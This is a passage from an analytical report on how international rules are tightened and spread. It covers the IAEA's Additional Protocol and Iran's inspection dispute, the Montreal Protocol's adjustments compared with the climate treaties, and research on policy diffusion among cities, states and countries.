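Rules for reporting trade were harder to agree on. In January 1992 the agency's staff proposed that governments report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and specialised equipment. Inspectors would then check that imported equipment had reached the declared plant and remained in use there. Canada, Russia, China and the United States doubted that such checks would be worth the money. Some developing countries objected to using a list of equipment written by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters they did not belong to. In 1993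 the Board approved a voluntary scheme. It covered exports and imports of nuclear material but only exports of equipment, and it gave inspectors no new access. Sweden had suggested a one-year trial of the scheme, and Egypt a two-year trial.

The 1997 Protocol kept these limits with only a few changes. It reuses the 1993 list of reportable exports, which omits "dual-use" goods (those with both nuclear and ordinary uses), although the United States had pressed to include them. The Protocol also provides no systematic verification of the trade reports. This resembles the voting model of Downs and colleagues, in which a regime that starts weak is hard to tighten. But the voluntary scheme was probably not the main cause of these limits. Governments had raised their objections in 1992, before anyone had reported anything, and would presumably have raised them against a complete treaty too. The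 scheme did give them a finished list to fall back on.

The agency tested other ideas more thoroughly. In late 1993 it began Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and two-year deadline, to work out the costs, legal basis and practicality of stronger safeguards. Its best-known trials were of environmental sampling, in which an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory analyses single particles for traces of enrichment or plutonium separation. Inspectors had first used the method in Iraq, where a defeated government could not object. It was not yet clear whether the method would work as a routine tool or whether other countries would accept it.

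Between September 1993 and March 1995, the agency collected water, sediment, plants, soil and surface swipes, mainly near nuclear facilities in 11 countries. Swipes taken on site gave unambiguous information about past and current activities. Water and soil carried recognisable traces up to several kilometres from a facility, depending on its operations and size.

The Board's decisions followed these results fairly closely. In 1993 Germany had doubted the reliability of environmental monitoring, and Britain had questioned its value over long distances. In 1995 the Board accepted sampling at any location that inspectors already had the right to visit. The agency's report that February had reached no final conclusion about longer-range sampling, and the Board did not approve sampling beyond existing access that year. The trials deserve more credit for environmental sampling than for any other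 change made after Iraq. The programme also separated proposals that the agency could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority, which allowed the agency to start on the first group in 1995.

Trials could do little to resolve objections of principle. Brazil pointed out that one Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. In June 1996, 28 of the 32 delegations that spoke in the Board's debate asked whether the new rules would apply to all states, including nuclear powers and countries outside the treaty. India and Pakistan flatly refused to be included. After five years of discussion, the United States wanted the Board to approve the draft at once, but most governments insisted on a negotiating committee. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board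 approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

The Protocol is a template for an agreement that each state signs separately with the agency, in addition to its existing one. It lets inspectors go anywhere on the site of a declared facility and visit closed-down plants. If they have a question about a state's declarations or find an inconsistency, they can also seek access to other places in the country. They can take samples outside declared facilities. They also get visas more easily, a change the staff proposed after studying the Chemical Weapons Convention.

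Rosenthal and colleagues put American leadership first among the reasons the talks succeeded. They worked mainly at American national laboratories with money from the US Department of Energy, which may have inclined them toward this view. But it has some independent support. According to a separate paper they cite on German policy, Germany at first delayed, then changed its position after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. Rosenthal and colleagues also credit the agency's technical work, the nuclear powers' willingness to accept parts of the Protocol, and shared alarm about Iraq, which could not influence the discussions after its defeat.

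The Board made its first repairs within a year of the discoveries in Iraq, before any field trials, which suggests that the crisis alone was enough to reopen rules that had stood for two decades. The trials then helped determine which tools governments trusted, but they did not bring reluctant governments to an agreement. Diplomatic pressure and concessions on cost look much more important for that.

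### Uptake and the states on older rules

Australia was the first country to bring a Protocol into force, in December 1997. The United States, the measure's chief promoter, signed in 1998 but did not bring its own version into force until January 2009. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted one. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a Protocol in force at the end of 2024, and by June 2025 the number had risen to 138.

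After a Protocol enters into force, the agency still has to evaluate whether the state has undeclared nuclear material. For 75 of the 137 states with a Protocol in force, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 2024. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material because its evaluation was still under way.

Governments' confidence in tested rules probably explains little of the growth in comprehensive agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its non-nuclear members to accept these agreements, and it forbids members to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply. A government that wanted a foreign reactor therefore had a strong reason to admit inspectors, whatever it thought of their record. The treaty does not require states to adopt the Protocol, so the fact that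 three-quarters of eligible states have done so is better evidence that improved rules can spread by consent. Some of those governments may still have joined to please an ally or a supplier, and the totals don't show how many did.

Several important states still have no Additional Protocol in force. In 2009, only six treaty members without nuclear weapons but with more than one nuclear facility lacked one: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Of these, IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists only Mexico as having since brought one into force. Belarus and Malaysia signed Protocols in 2005 but had not brought them into force either. These absences weaken the system more than the total of 137 suggests, because many of the states that joined have little or no nuclear material to inspect.

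States with little or no nuclear material have posed a separate problem. In 1974 the agency standardised a "small quantities protocol", which simplifies safeguards for them. This saved effort on countries that seemed to pose little risk, but made it harder for the agency to notice if that changed. In 2005 the Board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a revised text. Fifteen states still had the original in 2024, and the agency no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about such states. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024.

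Fiji and Mongolia both had Additional Protocols in force by 2006, yet kept the 1974 exemption until 2024. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, still have agreements in the style of the 1965 system that cover only particular items. Because each state has its own agreement with the agency, an improved model does not replace an old one until that state consents. This made it possible to introduce new rules without waiting for every state, but it also meant running several generations of rules at once.

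### Iran

Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but has never brought it into force. It applied the terms provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021. It has also rejected the rule on early notice of new plants, which was part of the 1992 changes. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained in June 2026 that Iran was still not applying that rule.

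The older, comprehensive agreement remained in force, and inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025. That month the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the inspectors left. In September Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming work. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November Iran declared that the September agreement was no longer in effect, according to a later agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

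A second war began in February 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). In mid-November the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. A bomb needs about 90 percent. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept the material in peaceful use, but this does not prove that Iran had diverted it.

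In Iraq, inspectors did not know that a weapons programme existed, whereas in Iran they had measured the stockpile and then lost track of it. Better reporting rules and sampling methods address the first kind of failure but do little about the second, which depends on whether a government lets inspectors in. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The agency says that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. It is hard to see what wording, adopted in stages or all at once, would have settled that dispute during a war. Grossi has asked for "gradual measures" towards normal inspections, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring for now, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear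 work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

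## Why did step-by-step tightening succeed for ozone and struggle for climate?

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. It is destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Governments have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, and the layer is recovering. But greenhouse gas emissions still rise each year, more than three decades after governments adopted the first climate treaty.

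The ozone and climate regimes both began with a framework convention and developed in stages, so the use of stages cannot by itself explain why ozone did so much better. Unusually, members of the ozone regime can tighten many of one another's limits by vote, whereas a new climate treaty or nuclear inspection agreement binds a state only if that state accepts it.

### Limits that tighten by vote

In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which did not limit any chemical. Its members agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and take measures if they found that human activities were harming the ozone layer. They also agreed to hold regular meetings, at which they could adopt protocols.

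The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. The original text, in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are firefighting gases. Members had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The protocol set no date for ending CFC use, and members could cancel the final cut by a two-thirds vote if the majority also accounted for two-thirds of members' consumption.

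The limits applied to the combined total of the five CFCs, with each gas weighted by how much ozone it was thought to destroy. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne, and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6 tonnes. A country could therefore start by cutting whichever gas was easiest to replace.

One of the two ways members can change the Protocol is an adjustment, which changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. Members try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote. Under the 1987 text, that majority had to represent at least half of members' consumption. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* now requires it to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members instead. An adjustment normally binds every member six months after the United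 Nations circulates it, including those that voted against it.

An amendment can add new chemicals or institutions, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

The limits on CFC-11 show what adjustments made possible. Suppose a developed country consumed 100 tonnes of it in 1986 and no other CFC. Successive versions of the Protocol would have allowed it these amounts, in tonnes:

| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustments | After the 1992 adjustments |
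|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1990 version of the schedule, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), replaced the small cut due in 1993 with much deeper ones from 1995. It also committed members to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. They sped it up by adjustment at Copenhagen that November, and the new limits bound all members from 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. That was just over three months before the first new cuts began. The amendment that members adopted in London in 1990 did not enter into force until 1992, and then only for states that had ratified it. Histories of the treaty often blur this difference between adjustments and amendments.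 For example, EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* attributes the faster CFC deadlines to the London and Copenhagen amendments, although members made those changes by adjustment.

The most recent amendment deals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the Protocol in 2009. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in Rwanda in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Developed countries must reduce HFC consumption to 15 percent of a baseline by 2036. India must freeze its consumption in 2028 and make its first cut in 2032.

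By 7 November 2025, 169 parties had accepted the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). A year later, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had accepted it, including the United States. allAfrica's *Rwanda* lists the 22 that had not, among them Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Algeria. If HFCs had already been on the Protocol's list, an adjustment could have bound all 198 parties within months.

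### Bringing in later adopters

The Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Forty-five states and the European Economic Community signed it. The regime therefore began with most of the large consumers and fairly modest duties, rather than with a small, committed group that later admitted reluctant states. However, China and India were not on the list of signatories and new members that Britain published in 1990, and both could have built up large CFC industries while others cut back.

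Developing countries could delay each cut by ten years if their use was below 0.3 kilograms per person a year and stayed there in the meantime. Producers elsewhere could keep making some CFCs to supply them, under separate limits that fell to zero in 2010. This resembles Gilligan's solution to the trade-off between breadth and depth, in which members accept different duties, although here the duties differed mostly in timing.

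The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed members only to "facilitate" aid for substitutes. In 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries help poorer ones pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as converting factories and training repair workers. The fund has operated since 1991, according to Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026).

Countries that did not join the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes the restrictions as a way to stop companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty. A non-member could avoid them by proving that it met the treaty's limits. In the current text, the restrictions also apply to members that have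 not accepted the controls on a particular chemical, which gives them a reason to ratify amendments as well as the original treaty.

Members also needed to know how quickly industry could give up each chemical. From 1990 they had to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. The panels help members see which uses have a good substitute, so members can set an end date for a chemical and exempt the few uses that still need it. Some of these exemptions last a long time. Developed countries' limit for halons reached zero in 1994, yet the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes members still discussing the use of halon 1301 in civil aircraft.

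World consumption of CFCs peaked at about 1.3 million tonnes in 1989 and is now close to zero, according to the environmental site PlenaMata. The Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 members had cut their consumption of all ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent, and developing countries by more than 87 percent. Most members met most of their targets well ahead of schedule. So later adopters did cut their consumption after signing, although these figures come from governments' own reports.

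### Illegal production of CFC-11

In 2018 atmospheric scientists showed that CFC-11 emissions were rising, although countries had reported phasing the gas out by 2010. Old foam releases it slowly, but emissions from that source should have been falling, so the reports were incomplete.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then surveyed companies in China's polyurethane foam industry, and more than 85 percent confirmed that they used CFC-11, according to EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. In 2019 a study of air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, as HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports. The US ocean and atmosphere agency reported that global CFC-11 emissions fell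 by 26 percent between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, and appeared to be back at their level before 2012 (NOAA, 2021).

CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the Protocol. Stephen Montzka, who led the 2018 study, concluded that the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. He seems right about the response, which brought emissions down within about a year of the discovery, but his conclusion overstates how well detection worked. Emissions had apparently been rising for several years before anyone reported it, and scientists measuring the air noticed the rise, rather than officials checking national reports.

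Scientists also could not locate all the sources. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* cites an estimate that eastern China accounted for 60 percent of the increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points. It also finds that emissions of HCFC-141b, which replaced CFC-11 in foam, rose by 6 percent from 2017 to 2021 while reported production for such uses fell. Either unreported production or leaks from discarded products could explain this.

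Members have been slower to improve monitoring than to tighten limits. At their November 2026 meeting they discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match what countries report. They encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

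### Experimentalist governance

Some scholars think the ozone regime succeeded because its members kept revising the rules. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call such arrangements experimentalist governance and developed a general theory of them, largely by studying the European Union. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel applied the theory to global regimes.

The theory describes a cycle in which participants first agree on broad goals and provisional ways of measuring progress. Local actors, such as national regulators or companies, then try to reach the goals in their own ways. In return for this freedom, they report their results, and peers who have worked on the same problem compare and question those results. Participants then revise the goals, measures and procedures based on what they have learned, and the cycle starts again. The approach suits problems for which nobody knows the best solution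 in advance. It may need a penalty severe enough to discourage actors from refusing to take part.

Suppose a foam manufacturer finds a good substitute for a banned gas, while an aircraft manufacturer tests several and none works. An expert panel compares the results. The treaty's members can then bring forward the general deadline and exempt aircraft until someone finds an alternative. A fixed treaty would have had to set both dates at the start, when nobody knew which industry would have more trouble.

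In *Fixing the Climate*, Sabel and Victor argue that this kind of problem-solving made the Montreal Protocol succeed and should guide climate policy too. They regard the Paris Agreement as at best a framework in which governments and companies can experiment locally and spread what works. *Do Montreal! A Review Article* presents their plan as an alternative to both the rigid, top-down Kyoto Protocol and the more flexible Paris Agreement.

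Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, sympathizes with their criticism of climate diplomacy but worries that their main example is the Montreal Protocol. She asks why its lessons have not advanced climate goals in the past three decades. If the procedure alone were enough, governments should have been able to copy it long ago.

The Protocol also fits the theory only in part. As the theory predicts, revision and expert review were central. But the first version already included numerical limits and trade restrictions, and adjustments bound even governments that opposed them. That is a lot of compulsion for a regime said to have worked through local experiment. Sabel and Victor could reply that compulsion made companies take the experiments seriously. This is plausible, but it makes it harder to credit the Protocol's success to learning and revision rather than to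 the penalties.

### Three climate treaties and the American exits

The climate regime began in 1992 with the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the US Senate ratified unanimously. Like the Vienna Convention, it left specific limits for later.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrial countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada left in 2012. Kyoto had no equivalent of the ozone adjustments for setting new targets, so when governments agreed on a second round, for 2013 to 2020, they had to adopt an amendment and wait for enough states to ratify it. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

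Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each country sets its own target and is supposed to submit a more ambitious one every five years. Their shared aim is to keep warming well below 2 degrees Celsius, and ideally to 1.5 degrees. On current policies, the United Nations expects about 2.8 degrees by the end of the century, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) gives a figure of 2.6 degrees from the research group Climate Action Tracker.

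The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but the treaty's minimum membership period and notice requirement delayed it until 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined within months. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

That month his administration also began to withdraw from the 1992 convention, which is due to take effect in 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)). This could matter more than leaving Paris. Presidents Obama and Biden relied on the convention to justify joining Paris without Senate approval (AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026)). At the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey, American lawmakers and governors promised that the country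 would return to Paris (Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026)), but a future president may not be able to rejoin as easily if the United States has left the convention by then.

As of November 2026, no other country had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention, according to André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 talks (Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026)). Even Argentina, whose president is politically close to Trump, has stayed. The agreement is therefore fairly durable in terms of membership. But membership requires little of a government that can choose its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so the continuing rise in emissions is a better indicator of the regime's strength.

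### How much credit does staging deserve?

Ozone depletion and climate change differ in ways unrelated to treaty design. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could expect to sell the replacements. Burning fossil fuels is part of almost every economic activity, and many coal and oil producers have no comparable product to switch to. A climate treaty with the same voting rules as the Montreal Protocol would still have asked governments to impose much larger changes on far more people.

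The ozone regime provides a rough test of how much substitutes matter, because it applied the same procedures to chemicals that were not equally easy to replace. For developed countries, the limit on halons reached zero seven years after they came under the Protocol, the limit on CFCs after nine years, and the limit on methyl bromide, a pesticide brought under control in 1992, after thirteen. Even then, members allowed exemptions for critical uses of methyl bromide, and the limits never covered its use for quarantine. Members had the same experts and broadly the same voting rules throughout, so something else must have slowed the methyl bromide phase-out. The difficulty of replacing the pesticide is a likely cause, although farmers' political influence may have contributed.

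Yet the supply of substitutes partly depended on the rules. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an institute that promotes fast action on climate, argues that the Protocol's binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest because they knew when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. On this view, a first limit encouraged research, which made substitutes cheaper and a stricter limit affordable, and adjustments let members adopt that limit quickly.

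In the model by Downs and colleagues, a treaty with modest initial requirements and a two-thirds voting rule should be hard to tighten. The Montreal Protocol started that way, yet within five years its members had replaced a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. The voting rule alone could not have done this, because two-thirds of members still had to want stricter limits. Many governments must have changed their minds as the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved. The treaty's adjustment procedure let them tighten the limits without another round of ratification, which probably saved several years.

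Trade restrictions are a competing explanation for the ozone regime's success, because they were already in the 1987 text, before any revisions. The Paris Agreement contains nothing similar. Members added the Multilateral Fund only in the first round of revisions, so in this case developing the regime in stages let governments fix a weakness in the original agreement. Earlier evidence from Bernauer and colleagues also linked financial help for developing countries to much wider ratification.

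These explanations are hard to separate because the ozone regime had all of them at once: few producers, workable substitutes, trade restrictions, aid and a fast way to revise limits. The climate regime has also worked in steps for more than thirty years, but without most of these features, and emissions have kept rising. This is strong evidence that working in steps is not enough. It probably still helped the ozone regime. Negotiators in 1987 agreed only to halve CFC use, so a treaty that nobody could revise would probably have left the other half in place.

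The Kigali Amendment is the closest thing to an experiment, because it applies the ozone regime's procedures to HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. The United States has accepted it while leaving the Paris Agreement, which suggests that a climate purpose does not by itself prevent a country from joining a treaty. But HFCs, like CFCs, are industrial chemicals with replacements, so even complete success would not show that the same procedures could phase out coal.

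Funding for that test is also shrinking. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). During the negotiations, allAfrica (2026) reported that the Protocol's technical panel had estimated developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion. India and many other later adopters have yet to make their first required cuts in HFCs, and will prepare for them with considerably less help than the panel thought necessary.

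## How do rules pass from the first adopters to later states?

In 1970 the West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law, which restricted how public offices could use computerised records about people. Sweden enacted the first national law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025). Most of them passed their laws after watching other countries do so. Outside the European Union, no government had to pass a data protection law unless it chose to join a treaty that required one, whereas members of the ozone regime could bind one another by vote.

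Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that others will choose it. Governments can also adopt the same policy independently. Many acquired computers at about the same time, and each might have passed the same law without knowing about Hesse's.

### Four channels

*Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) identifies four ways one government's choice can influence others: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. This report calls the last two pressure and imitation. Researchers can look for different evidence of each of the four.

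| Channel | Why a government adopts the rule | What should predict adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Results elsewhere changed its beliefs about what the rule does | Measured success among earlier adopters |
| Competition | It fears losing trade or investment to rivals that have the rule | Adoption by countries with similar exports or the same potential investors |
| Pressure | A stronger state or organisation made refusal costly | Dependence on a state or lender that wants the rule |
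| Imitation | It wants to resemble governments it respects, or experts have made the rule seem normal | Shared language, religion or history, and ties to professional groups |

Some of these tests are easy to get wrong. A country that trades heavily is not necessarily under competitive pressure to adopt a rule, because its rivals may not have adopted it either. To show that a powerful party pressured a state into adopting a rule, a researcher has to name that party, show that it wanted the rule and trace how it exerted influence. If governments are imitating others, the rule's results elsewhere should have little effect on whether they adopt it, and some will adopt rules that they can't yet carry out.

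Several channels can also operate at once, as with bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, whose study Simmons and colleagues summarise, found that developing countries were much more likely to sign these treaties when their main competitors had done so. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund also signed more often, which suggests some pressure, and signings rose in years when the treaties seemed to bring in more investment, which suggests some learning. Region, common language and colonial history had no detectable effect.

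The number of adopters over time is much less informative. Privatisation, open capital markets and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. A simple formula produces this shape. If $p$ is the share of states that already have a rule, suppose the share that adopts it in the next year is

$$k\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $k$ measures how strongly adopters influence the rest. With 100 states and $k = 0.4$, about two states adopt in a year that begins with 5 adopters, ten in a year that begins with 50, and two in a year that begins with 95.

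Any of the four channels could explain $k$. As adopters multiply, there are more results to learn from, more rivals with a possible advantage, more trading partners who can insist on the rule and a larger group of respected states to join. Governments that ignore one another can also produce the curve. Suppose each of 100 governments passes a data protection law once a certain share of its offices have computers. If 5 countries reach that point in the first five years, and then 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 5 in the following five-year periods, the running total is 5, 15, 35, 65, 85, 95 and 100, which is an S-shaped curve without any diffusion.

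The exact shape of the adoption curve may offer clues about how a rule spreads. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, shows that contagion, social influence and learning each affect the curve in a characteristic way, but warns that comparing curves cannot replace good data on individual adopters.

### Telling the channels apart

Cities provide far more cases than countries do. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or made it harder for young people to buy cigarettes. Then they gave each channel its own measure:

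- Learning: the share of the state's population that already lived under a local restriction.
- Competition: the population of nearby cities without the restriction, compared with the city's own.
- Imitation: whether the nearest larger city had acted.
- Pressure: whether the state had passed its own law or forbidden local ones.

All four mattered when tested separately. An increase of 10 percentage points in the population covered was associated with 49 percent higher odds that a city would adopt the restriction. A city with three neighbours of equal size that lacked the restriction had 14 percent lower odds than a city with no neighbours, presumably because its restaurants feared losing smokers to the next town. A city was about three times as likely to adopt the restriction if the nearest larger city had done so. Pressure worked against adoption in this case, as state laws that forbade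 local restrictions, a strategy the tobacco industry promoted, cut the odds by 94 percent.

When Shipan and Volden put all the measures into one model, the estimated effect of imitation shrank to about a 1.6-fold increase in the odds of adoption. Much of what had looked like copying the big neighbour was a response to restrictions across the whole state. The estimated effect of imitation also faded fastest, falling by nearly half when they used information from two years earlier, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This makes sense if cities that copy for appearances either do so quickly or lose interest. Larger cities responded more to the learning measure and less to competition and imitation, perhaps because they employ more people who can study a policy before adopting it.

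An obvious weakness of Shipan and Volden's measure of learning is that it doesn't include policy outcomes. They describe it as measuring the opportunity to learn, and argue that this is good enough here because cities rarely repealed smoking restrictions and health research found that the restrictions worked. Even so, the measure would count a city as learning if it followed a statewide fashion without looking at any evidence.

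A sharper test needs a policy with a measurable goal. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, used the Children's Health Insurance Program, under which American states design their own cover for children in poorer families. He counted a state as successful if it reduced the share of poor children without insurance. As Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, the method pairs every state with every other, once as the possible copier and once as the possible model, which makes 2,450 pairs a year for 50 states. A pair counts as possible copying when the possible copier adopts a feature that the possible model had the year before.

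Suppose Ohio introduces a waiting period in 2000, and Texas and Iowa already had one in 1999. The Ohio-Texas and Ohio-Iowa pairs both count as Ohio moving closer to another state's policy, although Ohio's officials may have looked at neither state. A single pair can't show that one state learned from another, but if policy changes across thousands of pairs tend to move states closer to the ones with better results, learning is a likely reason. Volden found this pattern in policy changes from 1998 to 2001. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut a programme's costs than for those that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. States also copied others that resembled them in politics, population and budget, not just their neighbours.

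This is better evidence of learning than the smoking study provides, but it comes from four years of one programme. Every state in the programme pursued the same goal and could compare its figures with the others'. Governments deciding on an international rule seldom have these advantages.

Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, applied a similar design to 18 rich countries and asked when one government followed another in cutting unemployment benefits. He looked at what happened to unemployment and to the governing party's vote in the country that had cut first. The vote mattered because cuts were unpopular. In a 1996 survey of 13 countries, an average of only 22.5 percent of people wanted their government to spend less on these benefits.

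Across 3,332 yearly observations of pairs of countries, neither unemployment results nor election results abroad made a difference on average, but both did when the analysis separated governments by party. For an entirely left-wing government, a good unemployment result abroad raised the probability of following a benefit cut by about 7 percentage points. For an entirely right-wing government, unemployment results had no clear effect, but a good election result abroad raised the probability by about 4 points. Right-wing governments probably already believed that lower benefits reduce unemployment, so they learned little from another example, but they were less sure whether voters would forgive them for a cut.

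Two governments can draw different lessons from the same trial, even if both reason well. Gilardi illustrates this with tax cuts. A policymaker who is almost certain that they reduce revenue will need a lot of contrary evidence to change their mind, while one who already favours them needs hardly any to go ahead. Governments can also select evidence that suits them. In a study that Simmons and colleagues summarise, Lee and Strang found that rich countries responded to signs that a smaller public sector helped their economies and heavily discounted signs that a larger one did.

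Politics can outweigh results. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had it. This could mean that states learned from their neighbours, but also that they competed with them or had similar problems. Since about 2000, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party have the law.

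The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how strongly party politics can affect whether and when states adopt a policy. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent after that. Republican-leaning states had more people who would benefit, yet they adopted the expansion later or not at all. When the original programme began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's politics did not predict when it joined. DellaVigna and Kim could not measure how well most of the 602 laws worked, but among those that economists had evaluated, party politics became more important to the adoption of both effective and ineffective policies.

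### How well does a trial predict results elsewhere?

Trial results may mislead even governments that are eager to learn. China has one of the world's most systematic programmes of policy trials, in which central ministries test a policy in selected localities before deciding whether to extend it to the whole country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examined how informative these trials were. Its database, built from 19,812 government documents, covers 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper.

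An earlier version of the study, Wang and Yang (2021), found that more than 80 percent of the experiments favoured localities with stronger economies. Local politicians also put in extra effort during a trial that nobody could repeat when the policy went national. An official whose career depends on superiors has good reason to make a ministry's project succeed. Wang and Yang conclude that the central government did not fully allow for these distortions when it interpreted the results, so some national policies may be poorly suited to places that did not test them.

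A hypothetical food inspection scheme shows how large the error can be. A country has 100 districts. In 20 well-run districts, the scheme prevents 30 cases of food poisoning a year, and in each of the other 80 it prevents 10. If every district adopts it, the average benefit is

$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 80 \times 10}{100} = 14 \text{ cases per district}$$

The ministry asks for ten volunteers and gets seven well-run districts and three others, which would prevent an average of 24 cases each. The volunteers also want to impress the ministry, so they hire temporary inspectors, who prevent four more cases in each district. The trial therefore shows a benefit of 28 cases per district, twice the average the whole country would get.

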